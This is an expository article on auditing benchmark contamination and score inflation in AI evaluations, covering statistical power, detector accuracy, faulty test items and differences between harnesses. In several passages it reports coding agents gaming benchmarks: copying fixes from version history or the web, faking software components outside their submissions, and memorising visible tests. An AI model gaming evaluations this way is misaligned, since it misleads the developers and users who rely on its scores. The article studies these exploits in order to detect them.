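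Chance also affects results on individual tasks. In the September 2026 paper *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, Dan and colleagues report that 186 of one model's passes became failures after the leaks were closed, while 15 failures became passes. If closing the leaks had made no difference, about as many results should have changed in each direction, so chance probably explains only a small part of the 186. Running the test twice with the leaks open would show directly how many results change by chance.

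Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how the company became suspicious when its coding model's score on SWE-bench Pro jumped but its scores on other benchmarks did not. The model had been finding solutions in the version history. After Poolside fixed that leak, a review of the transcripts uncovered several more kinds of exploit.

Dan and colleagues saw something similar after blocking the network. When some agents couldn't download a software component, they made a fake one outside the files they were submitting. Their work passed in the environment where they had made the fake, but failed when the researchers applied only the submitted changes to a fresh copy of the project. Grading in a fresh copy stops this kind of exploit but can't detect a fake component inside the submission.

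### Answers found by search agents

For agents that answer questions by searching the web, turning off the network would remove the task itself. An auditor has to look for leaks in what the agent finds. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels:

- The addresses in the search results reveal the benchmark's name or a question's identifier.
- A page gives context about the test question that narrows the search.
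- A page contains both the question and its answer.

Only the last of these hands the agent the answer, so counting all three together would overstate how often agents could simply copy it.

An auditor can block the web pages that contain answers and rerun the affected questions. Anthropic did this in March 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. An improved detector flagged 11 answers from a version that used several agents at once. When Anthropic reran those questions with the leaks blocked, 8 of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24.

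For the single-agent version, Anthropic marked three newly flagged answers wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. That correction may be too large, since the model might have reached some of those answers without using leaked ones. These counts include only the cases that Anthropic's earlier detector had missed, so they don't show how often the model found leaked answers overall.

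### Rescoring old answers with stronger tests

Some wrong answers pass because the tests are too weak. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and used them to regrade repairs that agents had already submitted. They first found the code that the reference repair affects and had a language model write tests for any parts the existing tests didn't run. The model then wrote wrong repairs that were plausible enough to pass, and added tests to reject them.

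The top 30 agents had submitted 11,041 repairs that passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. The leading agent fell from first place to fifth as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%.

All 30 agents changed rank, but that alone is little evidence of how large the problem is. UTBoost, an earlier set of additional tests, lowered scores by only 0.7 points on average but still changed the ranks of 24 agents, because many of the scores were so close.

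Stronger tests can also reject correct work. Yu and colleagues read through their tests and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the reference repair. They corrected these tests before calculating the main results. When they excluded those 53 tasks, the new tests rejected 1,683 repairs, about 15% of the total, and the average score fell by 11.2 points instead of 14.6.

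Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. In one task, the agent must change how a program passes a database password to another program. Twenty-five repairs work when the password is text but fail when it is a number, a case the original tests didn't cover. Yu and colleagues count all 25 as wrong, but a programmer who expects passwords to be text might accept them.

Dan and colleagues use a stricter check when they change a task's instructions. An engineer who has seen neither the original task nor the reference solution writes a new solution, which must pass the hidden tests. The same method could check whether stronger tests are too strict. Several engineers would write repairs independently, and the tests would be too strict if they rejected any sound ones.

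Most of the rejected repairs were probably mistakes rather than gaming. In a sample of 100, Yu and colleagues found 47 with faulty logic and 35 that fixed only part of the problem. The leading agent's 16.6-point drop therefore measures how often the original tests accepted faulty repairs, and gaming accounts for only an unknown part of it.

A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues sampled 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and found 97 (65%) where the benchmark's own tests had accepted at least one repair that the stronger tests rejected. The share on SWE-bench Verified was 50%. The Pro sample included only tasks that at least one agent had passed, which accounts for some of the difference.

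Faulty grading can lower scores too. In 44 runs of the old SWE-bench Pro, the grader couldn't install its hidden tests because the agent had edited a file that the tests also needed to change. In another task, agents followed the instructions and reported an application's name as "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". After Dan and colleagues clarified the instructions, all five systems they compared solved the task. An auditor who removes only the false passes would therefore make the corrected score too low.

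### Comparing visible and hidden tests

When an agent can see the tests, it may write a program that passes them and does little else. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) checks for this by grading each program with a second, hidden set of tests. Its 30 tasks range from a small program that reads data files to an operating system core of about 110,000 lines of code.

The agent receives a written specification and can run the visible tests repeatedly. These tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine features in ways the specification requires. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would do both in one query. The measure is

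*gap = visible tests passed (%) − hidden tests passed (%)*

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many failed a large share of the hidden ones. The largest gap between visible and hidden test scores was 21 points on tasks with fewer than 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on those with more than 25,000. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs.

According to the paper's abstract, the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. In the detailed analysis, the figure is about 27 points and describes the 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of runs exceed. The typical gap may grow more slowly. Code size is also a poor predictor of the gap on any particular task, with an *R²* of 0.21.

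Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as a sign of gaming because the hidden tests add no new requirements. But combining features is harder than building them separately, and an honest programmer can make mistakes doing it. The researchers found larger gaps in weaker models, as one would also expect if many of the failures were ordinary bugs.

A third set of tests, checking the same individual features as the visible tests but with new inputs, could help separate the two explanations. Suppose a program passes 98% of the visible tests, 95% of the new single-feature tests and 60% of the combined tests. Only 3 points of the 38-point gap would be evidence that the agent had fitted its program to the visible tests. The other 35 would come from the difficulty of combining features. A program that had memorized the visible tests would also fail most of the new single-feature tests.

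### Breaking a rule or misreading the task

Programmers often look up existing fixes, and the standard instructions that Ludwig and colleagues used neither allowed nor prohibited this. When the agents had network access, the judges found attempted exploits in 61% to 90% of runs on SWE-bench Multilingual. Telling the agents to work independently reduced this to between 10% and 14%. Much of the original behaviour may therefore have come from unclear instructions, as some of GPT-5's exploits in *ImpossibleBench* probably did.

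Whether a looked-up repair inflates the score depends on what the score is for, as with training on similar tasks. If the aim is to test whether an agent can get software fixed with the usual tools, looking up a repair may be part of the job. Jain makes a similar point and advises evaluators to choose which behaviour to measure before deciding what the agent can access.

The attempts that remained after the explicit instruction are harder to excuse, but their rate is less certain. In that condition, the judges flagged attempts in only 13% to 14% of Qwen's runs, and people disagreed with the judges on 11% to 23% of the decisions about Qwen's runs, so the true rate could be well above or below the reported one.

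Exploit rates also vary with the model and the rest of the setup. Jain found more attempts when the instructions told the model to keep working without stopping. In Cursor's tests on SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 found the fix online in 57% of runs. When Dan and colleagues tested Opus 5 on their revised version with the network open, it contacted code-hosting sites in only 5%. The newer model may be less inclined to look for answers, but the two groups also used different test environments, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the model.

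## How many items an audit needs, and how often detectors are wrong

An audit that tests too few items can miss a real effect. An audit's power is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. They also limit the risk of reporting an effect when there is none, usually to 5%. The number of items needed to meet both targets depends on the size of the effect and the type of comparison.

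### Detecting a score gap

Suppose a model answers about 70% of items correctly, and an auditor wants to detect a 5-point gap between an old benchmark and a replica. The two sets contain different items, so chance affects each score separately. With accuracy *p* and gap *d*,

*items per set = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 2 · p(1 − p) / d² = 7.84 · 0.42 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,320*

A measured gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, in either direction, to be significant at the 5% level. The true gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that threshold for 80% of audits to reach it.

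GSM8K's entire test set has 1,319 items, which is barely enough. With 500 items in each set, the smallest gap an audit would detect 80% of the time is about 8 points. With 30 items in each, the size of one year's AIME, it is about 33 points.

Rewording takes fewer items because the auditor compares each item with its own rewording. Pairs with the same result on both versions contribute nothing to the gap. If *q* is the share of pairs with different results,

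*pairs = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (q − d²) / d²*

With *q* = 15% and a 5-point gap, the model solves only the original in 10% of pairs and only the rewording in 5%. The formula gives 7.84 · 0.1475 / 0.0025, so the audit needs about 460 pairs.

To attribute the gap to exposure, the auditor also has to subtract the ordinary gap, which has its own random error. If the control items vary as much as the benchmark items, the audit needs about 930 benchmark pairs and 930 control pairs.

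Simulations by Opoku and Banahene show that this second requirement makes an advantage much harder to detect. With 200 GSM8K items, their interval for the observed gap detected a 10-point advantage about 95% of the time and a 5-point advantage about half the time. Their full claim rule, which also corrects for the ordinary gap, detected the 10-point advantage in 58% of audits, even with 800 benchmark items and 200 control items. They have since designed an audit with 800 benchmark items and 900 control items but have not yet run it.

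These formulas also rely on approximations that can fail in small audits. When Opoku and Banahene checked every possible 50-item sample from a benchmark on which few items showed any gap, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 91% of the time. They therefore use a more conservative interval for audits with fewer than 200 items. With 100 items, that interval extends 27 points either way, which is too wide to detect a 10-point advantage.

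### Related items, repeated runs and random seeds

The formulas count independent items. In a reading test with five questions on each passage, a model that misunderstands one passage may get several questions wrong. If each group has *k* items and their results have a correlation of *r*, the auditor must multiply the number of items by

*1 + (k − 1) · r*

With five questions per passage and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so the audit needs about 1,010 pairs instead of 460, drawn from some 200 passages. Near-duplicates need the same treatment. Shihab and colleagues group items that come from the same source and count the groups.

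Running the model several times on the same items reduces the noise from chance differences between runs, but not the noise from differences between items. Suppose each source accounts for half the variation in the 70% example. Averaging ten runs then reduces the requirement from 1,320 items per set to about 725, and no number of runs could reduce it below 660. An auditor who ran 132 items ten times and treated the results as 1,320 separate items would expect 80% power but have only about 22%.

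In training experiments, the unit of analysis is the training run, because everything that happens in a run affects all of its items. Opoku and Banahene trained two very small models with ten random seeds each. The larger of the two effects, 4.3 points, was not clearly above zero because that model's scores varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points for its clean copies against 1.6 for the other model's. Judging by the width of the effect's interval, they would have needed about 30 seeds to detect it with 80% power.

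### Testing many models

Correcting for multiple tests also takes more items. With ten models, the threshold drops to 0.005, which raises 1.96 in the formula to 2.81. The required number of pairs rises from 460 to about 785, and the number of items per set rises from 1,320 to about 2,240.

A less strict method limits the expected share of false findings among the models the auditor flags. The auditor sorts the ten p-values and compares the smallest with 0.005, the next with 0.010, and so on up to 0.050. The auditor then finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, and flags that model and every model with a smaller p-value. This helps if several models are contaminated, but a single contaminated model still has to meet the strictest threshold.

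Neither correction removes the ordinary gap, however many models the auditor tests.

### The limit on detecting exposure

A memory-based detector has a different task from a score comparison. It gives each item a number, such as the model's loss on its text, and the auditor asks whether the average differs from that of clean items. Shihab and colleagues measure how well a detector separates the two groups by its efficacy:

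*efficacy = |average for seen items − average for clean items| / standard deviation for clean items*

If only a fraction α of the benchmark leaked, the average shifts by only that fraction of the difference. The strength of the evidence is therefore α times the efficacy times the square root of the number of items. For a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power,

*items needed = (2.486 / (α · efficacy))²*

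With an efficacy of 0.5, an audit needs 2,472 items if a tenth of the benchmark leaked and 99 if half of it did. The table shows the smallest exposed fraction, in percent, that an audit can detect according to the formula.

| Efficacy | 100 items | 500 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | None | None | 78.6 | 35.2 |
| 0.25 | 99.5 | 44.5 | 31.5 | 14.1 |
| 0.50 | 49.7 | 22.2 | 15.7 | 7.0 |
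| 1.00 | 24.9 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 3.5 |

These figures assume that the auditor knows the clean average exactly. If the auditor has to estimate it from an equal number of clean items, the requirement rises from 2,472 items to 4,944 of each kind. With only 250 clean items, no benchmark would be large enough.

A better statistical test can't entirely overcome the shortage of items. Shihab and colleagues prove that the power of any test with a 5% false-alarm rate is at most

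*0.05 + ½ · √((1 + α²ρ²)^m − 1)*

where *m* is the number of items and *ρ* measures how different seen and clean items look in everything the auditor can observe. No detector's efficacy can exceed *ρ*. With 100 items, a tenth of them exposed, and *ρ* = 0.5, the limit is about 32%.

### Where the formula failed

Shihab and colleagues tested the formula by splitting collections of text at random and training small models on one half, so the seen and unseen texts differed only by chance. Nine of their 12 combinations of model and text passed the checks they had set in advance. One check was that a classifier without access to the model could not tell the halves apart.

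For a leak of 20%, the formula gave sample sizes of 14 to 72 items in these nine cases. Those sizes were supposed to give 80% power, but the actual power was between 1% and 74%. In the eight cases where the researchers could estimate the correct number of items, the formula typically gave about 60% of that number.

The estimates of efficacy were probably not the main problem, because efficacy had stayed fairly stable across parts of the data in a related test. The formula treats averages as normally distributed, which is a poor approximation for a few dozen items. The test was also stricter than its nominal 5% false-alarm rate, which reduces power. The researchers did not separate these two causes. Both should matter less with thousands of items, but the researchers did not test the formula at that scale.

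They replaced it with a simulation. The auditor starts with items the model is known to have seen and others it is known not to have seen, and draws many artificial audits from half of them. After finding an audit size with enough statistical power, the auditor checks it on the other half and increases it if necessary. If no size within the limit works, the method gives no recommendation.

The simulation gave no recommendation in one of the nine cases, where the formula's sample size of 22 items had yielded 1% power. In the other eight, it recommended 30 to 120 items, with power between 78.5% and 92%. But outsiders usually can't run this simulation, because they rarely know which items a closed model has seen.

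Shihab and colleagues also derived a guaranteed lower limit on the exposed fraction that requires very few assumptions about the detector, but it was zero in every audit they ran. The method would need roughly 3,500 to 79,000 items in each group to establish that 10% to 20% of a benchmark had leaked, so a result of zero is almost no evidence about whether items leaked.

### How visible a planted leak is

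The type of leak affects the efficacy, and therefore the number of items an audit needs. Shihab and colleagues added questions from the reading test SQuAD, four copies of each, to the training data of a model with 160 million parameters. For each of five seeds, they also trained a clean model, and they measured the gap between each model's average loss on leaked questions and on held-out ones. The table gives the contaminated model's gap minus the clean model's gap. The last column applies the formula to these results.

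| What leaked | Difference in standard deviations | Items needed if 10% leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer, word for word | 1.01 | 610 |
| Paraphrased question with its answer | 0.70 | 1,260 |
| Text with its words shuffled | 0.44 | 3,190 |
| Answer only | −0.01 | No measurable signal |

The order was the same for all five seeds. But the paraphrase experiment used 138 questions and the others used 200, so the types of leak are not strictly comparable.

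The clean copies prevented a false finding. In the models trained on answers alone, the leaked and held-out questions differed by 0.19 standard deviations, which looked like a weak trace of the leak, but the clean copies showed the same difference.

### How often detectors are wrong

In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, three methods together gave 201 correct answers in 335 trials on 25 models, but their individual accuracy differed widely.

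| Method | Correct | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 105 of 144 (73%) | Needs unseen text that closely matches the suspect set |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 25 of 47 (53%) | Needs a lot of text to generate a convincing substitute |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 (49%) | Can't tell the training and test portions of a data set apart |

CoDeC may also answer "uncertain", which counts as not correct here, so its 49% is not directly comparable with guessing.

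LLM Dataset Inference misses data that models trained on much more often than it wrongly flags data they did not, a difference that its overall accuracy does not show. It detected 23 of the 48 data sets that the models had trained on and wrongly flagged 14 of the 96 that they had not. If an auditor applied it at these rates to 100 combinations of model and benchmark, 20 of them contaminated, it would flag about 10 contaminated combinations and 12 of the 80 clean ones, so more than half of the flags would be wrong.

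All 14 false alarms came from MMLU, the reading test DROP and a set of Polish training examples. For MMLU and DROP, the method compared the training portion with the test portion and flagged the training portion in every model, though none had trained on it. The two portions probably differ in difficulty or style, and more items would only make such a difference look more significant.

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference avoids the need for matching text by generating its own. With 2,000 documents, the generated text was so unlike the original that a classifier could often tell them apart without using the audited model. Training the generator on almost the full collections raised the number of correct answers in the same 32 trials from 12 to 23, but few benchmarks contain that much text.

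Detectors that judge single items do well in some settings and fail in others. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, reviewed 50 papers and tested three common assumptions: that models are more confident about text they have seen, reproduce more of it, and vary less when continuing it. On pre-training data, detectors built on these assumptions performed near chance, with AUCs around 0.5. On fine-tuning data, one detector reached an AUC of 0.994 on a medical data set, but the results for the same model on another data set were near chance.

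When the seen and unseen texts came from different fields, the same detectors mainly measured how predictable each field was. Their AUC was high when the seen texts came from the more predictable field, which made them look accurate, and low when the unseen texts did.

A detector that does little better than chance on single items can still detect a leak of a whole benchmark, because small differences add up over many items. If the detector's numbers are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, an AUC of 0.6 corresponds to an efficacy of about 0.36. By the formula, detecting a leak of a tenth of the benchmark would then take about 4,800 items. Detecting a leak of the whole benchmark would take about 50, although the formula tends to be too optimistic with so few items.

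### Blind trials of detectors

Researchers who develop a detector usually know which models are contaminated when they choose its settings. In a blind trial, one team prepares the models and another has to identify the contaminated ones.

1. The first team trains clean and contaminated copies of several models, varying the dose, the wording and the stage of the leak. It also trains some models on similar tasks but not on test items, since a detector should not mistake those for contaminated ones.
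2. It gives each model a random code and publishes a hash of the answer key.
3. The second team may tune its detector on a few labelled models. It then submits a verdict and an estimate of the inflation for each coded model.
4. The first team opens the key and counts misses and false alarms separately.

The trial needs many models because each clean model gives only one chance to observe a false alarm. If a detector raises no false alarms on 20 clean models, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, the trial needs 59 clean models with no false alarms.

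A 2026 competition, described in *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026), used part of this design. Entrants had to decide whether a model had trained on particular code files. They developed their methods on two sizes of StarCoder2, and the organisers ran them on hidden files and on Mellum, a model the entrants had not been told about. The winner, SERSEM, had an AUC of 0.77 on the smaller StarCoder2 and 0.75 on Mellum. The other entry and the three standard methods scored between 0.56 and 0.61. The other entry had reached 0.66 in its developers' own tests but only 0.59 on the hidden files for the same model.

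To stop entrants from recognising files by their vocabulary, the organisers trained a classifier on the words in each file and kept only the files it misclassified. This may have reversed the clues instead of removing them, so a method trained on the labelled files could learn that words typical of unseen files now indicate seen ones. Katzy and colleagues don't report how well a text-only classifier did on the final files, so some of SERSEM's lead could come from such clues. The competition also tested whether methods could recognise single files, not whether they could detect that a benchmark had leaked or measure how much a leak had raised a score.

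Research on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger switches on, offers a closer model for a blind trial. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a series of challenges in which teams tuned their detectors on labelled clean and poisoned models, then submitted the detectors to a server that held other models. The organisers tested the best detectors again on a third group of models. A contamination trial could use the same three-way split.

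### Leaks that detectors miss

Such a trial should include models trained further after the leak, because detection can weaken while the inflated score remains. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, added half the questions from each of six mathematics and science benchmarks to the training data of a seven-billion-parameter model. Its average score was 47.2%, against 38.4% for a copy trained without the test questions.

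The researchers then used ten detectors to separate the leaked questions from the other half. The best had an average AUC of 0.89 before further training and 0.80 after it. For a simple detector based on loss, the AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.61. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 questions each, so the averages are more reliable than the results for single benchmarks.

The contaminated model still scored 45.6% after the further training. Wang and colleagues put the remaining inflation at 7.1 points, but they compared this score with the clean model's score before it had the same training. That training raised the clean model's score to 40.5%, so the remaining inflation was about 5 points.

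In another experiment, researchers contaminated four models that had already learned to reason step by step. Average scores rose by 3 to 12 points, yet most detectors did little better than guessing. The models had also become more confident about the questions that had not leaked, so the leaked and unleaked halves looked alike. Testing more items would not solve this, because the formula for exposure assumes that a leak leaves unexposed items unchanged.

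Wang and colleagues recommend that developers release more of the model versions they save during training. Outsiders could then test a model at several stages, including some before later training has weakened the signs of a leak.

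## What the measurements can and cannot establish

A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct faults in the test items or differences in how evaluators run the test. Either problem can create a score gap in a clean model or hide one in a contaminated model, whichever design the auditor uses.

### Faulty items

OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks and judged 59.4% of them flawed. It audited only tasks that o3 often failed, so this rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The audit does set a minimum of 82 flawed tasks out of 500. A model that solved every other task would score about 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%. In one flawed task, the description mentions a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also check fixes for two other bugs. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

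For SWE-bench Pro, an automated filter selected 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all 731). In a separate review, software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). The best pass rate on the 731 tasks was 80.3%. If the engineers are right, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 65.9%, so at least 14 points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks.

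Weak tests easily explain some of those points, because they let incomplete repairs pass. OpenAI reports that weak tests were the fault engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark. At least 5 points still come from tasks whose instructions or tests should have made most honest work fail. The models may have guessed or remembered the missing requirements, or the engineers may have been too strict. With the agents' lower count, about 4 points remain to be explained.

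An invented example shows how broken tasks can mislead an audit. An old benchmark has 100 tasks, and 30 of them are broken because their tests require a function name that the description doesn't mention. A replica has 100 sound tasks that are as hard as the old benchmark's other 70.

| Model | Sound old tasks passed (of 70) | Broken old tasks passed (of 30) | Old score | Replica score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
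| A: clean | 42 | 0 | 42 | 60 |
| B: memorized solutions to 18 sound tasks | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| C: remembers 18 of the required names | 42 | 18 | 60 | 60 |
| D: clean and more able | 60 | 0 | 60 | 86 |

Model B's equal scores on the old benchmark and the replica suggest that it is clean, but the leak added 18 points to its old score. Model C looks as capable as model D on the old benchmark, but its extra passes come from memorized answers. A clean control such as model A would reveal both problems, because its old score is 18 points below its replica score. Dropping the 30 broken tasks also helps, because B would then score 86% on the old benchmark and 60% on the replica, while C would score 60% on both.

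### Choosing which items to drop

The way auditors look for faulty items can bias the corrected score. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed questions from six benchmarks. Of the 308 errors they classified, only 19 were the model's, and the rest came from faulty questions, wrong reference answers or graders that rejected correct answers. After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

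The model answered about 95 of 202 questions correctly before the correction and 91 of 116 after it, so its score rose entirely because the correction removed questions. The physicists had reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed on every attempt in an earlier run. Faulty questions that it passed stayed in the test, including any for which it had memorized a wrong reference answer.

Dropping one model's failures also tends to favour that model. GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 all started at about 47% but ended at 78.7%, 75.7% and 72.8%. This selection could explain the order, though the models may also differ on sound questions. The result for CMT-Benchmark, 50 problems on the physics of materials, is more convincing because the physicists reviewed every question. They repaired 29 and dropped one, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

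Auditors can avoid this bias by judging the items before they see any model's answers. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI agent do this for 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, using only the task files. The agent flagged major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. People who checked 56 of these findings fully agreed with 73% of them, so dropping every flagged task would remove some sound ones. Wang and colleagues recommend publishing the raw score alongside a score that excludes the flagged tasks.

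### Same models, different conditions

Repairing a benchmark can change scores a great deal even when the models stay the same. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released the result as version 2.1. They ran 19 agents on both versions. The table shows the average pass rate, in percent, for four of the repaired tasks.

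| Task | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 | Fault in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5.0 | 80.0 | The test rejected folders that held anything besides the source file |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5.0 | 69.2 | The location of a settings file was unclear, and resources were too tight |
| sam-cell-seg | 0.0 | 53.3 | The instructions and the test used different forms of input |
| overfull-hbox | 53.3 | 36.7 | The grader had no correct answer for comparison, so bad work passed |

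Across the 28 tasks, the average pass rate rose from about 35% to 48%, which adds roughly 4 points to the average score on the whole benchmark. Individual agents' scores changed by up to 12 points. An auditor who compared one model's score on version 2.0 with another's on version 2.1 could easily mistake the effect of the repairs for a difference between the models.

Repairs can also remove an advantage that comes from memory. A model that remembered the hidden rule about the folder could already pass polyglot-c-py in version 2.0, so it would gain less from the repair than other models of similar ability. But a small gain is only weak evidence of memory, because a careful agent might have tidied the folder without knowing the rule.

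Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and sets its limits. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher on Terminal-Bench with OpenAI's Codex harness than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's basic harness. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as much time, most of that gap disappeared, and the gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5. The models had scored lower with Terminus-2 mostly because they were slower with it.

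Scores also depend on the memory and processing power available during the test. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, one Claude model scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with unlimited resources than with strict limits, using the same harness and tasks. On SWE-bench, five times as much memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

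Chance adds to these differences. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, reports that across 60,000 agent runs collected on SWE-bench Verified, a score based on one run per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the run used.

Published comparisons often mix scores from different setups. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) includes among its examples Claude Opus 5's score on AutomationBench, which is 26.9% in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's. The two companies may have used different benchmark versions, harnesses, effort settings (how much reasoning a model does before it answers) or scoring rules. An auditor who took the old score from one table and the new score from the other would find a 23-point gap in a model that may be uncontaminated.

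Identical settings can still create a score gap between two test sets. Suppose the time limit is one hour for both, but an agent typically needs 30 minutes for an old task and 50 minutes for a new one. More of its attempts on the new tasks will run out of time, so it will score lower on them even if it has seen neither set. An auditor can run both sets again with a much longer limit, and if the gap closes, the time limit caused it.

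The prompt needs a similar check, because a developer may have tuned it on the old benchmark. A gap that shrinks when the auditor switches to a plain prompt is probably due to this tuning, not to memorized items.

### Levels and rankings

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt argues that a benchmark can rank models correctly even when their scores are unreliable. Models that did well on ImageNet also did well on other image tests, although their accuracy differed from test to test. Researchers also built a data set called ImageNot from noisy web images, matching ImageNet in size but making it as different as possible in other ways. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt therefore calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

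The argument works best when a change affects every model in much the same way, as the harder images in the ImageNet replication did. Hardt acknowledges that this is often not the case for language models, because some have been prepared for a test more than others. Giving every model the same preparation can help. Wang and Heckel found that GSM8K and MathQA ranked the same models differently before such preparation and much more similarly afterwards.

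The Terminal-Bench repairs also largely preserved the order of the agents. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958, and no agent moved by more than three places. But a high correlation across 19 agents is weak evidence about the order of the best few. If the top three had finished in reverse order and the others had kept their places, the correlation would still be 0.993. The ranking is probably reliable enough for a researcher who wants to know whether a new training method beats one from three years ago, but it isn't reliable enough for a buyer choosing between first and second place.

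Some changes to a benchmark's tests or scoring alter which system ranks first. With stronger tests, the top agent on SWE-bench Verified fell to fifth, and ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from first of four to last when *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave no credit for leaked items. Both cases show that a ranking can depend on faults that affect some models more than others, though neither new ranking is necessarily the true one.

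Another problem with rankings that combine several tasks is that adding weak models can reorder the leaders. Suppose a leaderboard adds up each model's places and the lowest total wins. Model A beats model B on two tasks and loses to it on a third, so A leads with 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 to B's 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. Then two weak models join, finishing last on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A's total rises to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 while B's stays at 5, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can have the same effect.

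### What the score is for

A model with an inflated score may still be very capable. If a leak raised its score from 65% to 80%, it can solve 65% of the items without the leak, and its ability on other tasks may be higher or lower. Before concluding that a model lacks a skill, an auditor would need to test it with several kinds of valid, unfamiliar items.

A clean result shows that a score reflects performance on the kind of item tested, not that the benchmark predicts useful work. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 87.5% on the corrected version of CritPt, a benchmark of research-style physics problems. But when Ansari and colleagues gave GPT-based agents several open problems in theoretical physics, the agents did not fully solve any of them. That is too few problems to establish how far the agents fall short of physicists.

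In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo distinguishes two uses of a score. A development team uses it as a compass, to tell whether a change is an improvement, and may waste a training run if the score is misleading. A regulator or customer uses it as a certificate that a system is good enough, and a wrong score may harm people who had no say in the test. The development team needs only a roughly correct ranking, while the regulator or customer needs a score whose absolute value is trustworthy and evidence that the test resembles the intended use. A company can get some of that evidence from a pilot, but a regulator often has to decide before anyone has used the system.

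### A report on an audit whose designs disagree

Suppose auditors test a commercial model on a public benchmark of 640 short questions. Before running any model, they drop 40 faulty questions. The model scores 84% on the remaining 600, 83% on rewordings of them and 75% on a replica with 600 new questions. On 600 private pairs of original and reworded questions, rewording makes no difference to the score. Six older models, which finished training before the benchmark came out, average 55% on the public questions and 52% on the replica. The auditors also try and fail to get the commercial model to recite the benchmark.

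| Heading | What the auditors report |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Inflation of the score on 600 public questions, in percentage points |
| Access | The model's answers, through the developer's API |
| Controls | 600 private pairs for the rewordings; six older models for the replica; the same prompt, effort setting and length limit throughout |
| Smallest detectable effect, with 80% power | Rewording: 5.6 points. Replica: 7.1 points. Memory probe: unknown |
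| Estimate and 95% interval | Rewording: 1 point (−3 to 5). Replica: 6 points (1 to 11). Memory probe: no questions recited |
| Exclusions | 40 faulty questions; including them lowers the replica estimate to 5 points |
| Conflicts of interest | The developer paid for the API use but did not see the results before publication |

The replica estimate is 6 points, which is the raw gap of 9 minus the older models' gap of 3. It differs from the rewording estimate by 5 points, with a margin of error of nearly 6. Chance could therefore explain the difference, even though the replica estimate's interval excludes zero and the rewording estimate's interval includes it.

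If the difference is real, it has at least two plausible explanations. A leak may have helped the model on the rewordings too, as in the GSM8K experiments, or the new questions may be harder for strong models than the older models' results suggest. If the new questions are really 6 points harder instead of 3, the replica estimate falls to 3 points, with an interval from −2 to 8.

Averaging the two estimates would be a mistake, because the replica can detect kinds of memorization that the rewordings miss. The memory probe is inconclusive, because nobody knows how large a leak it would miss in this model.

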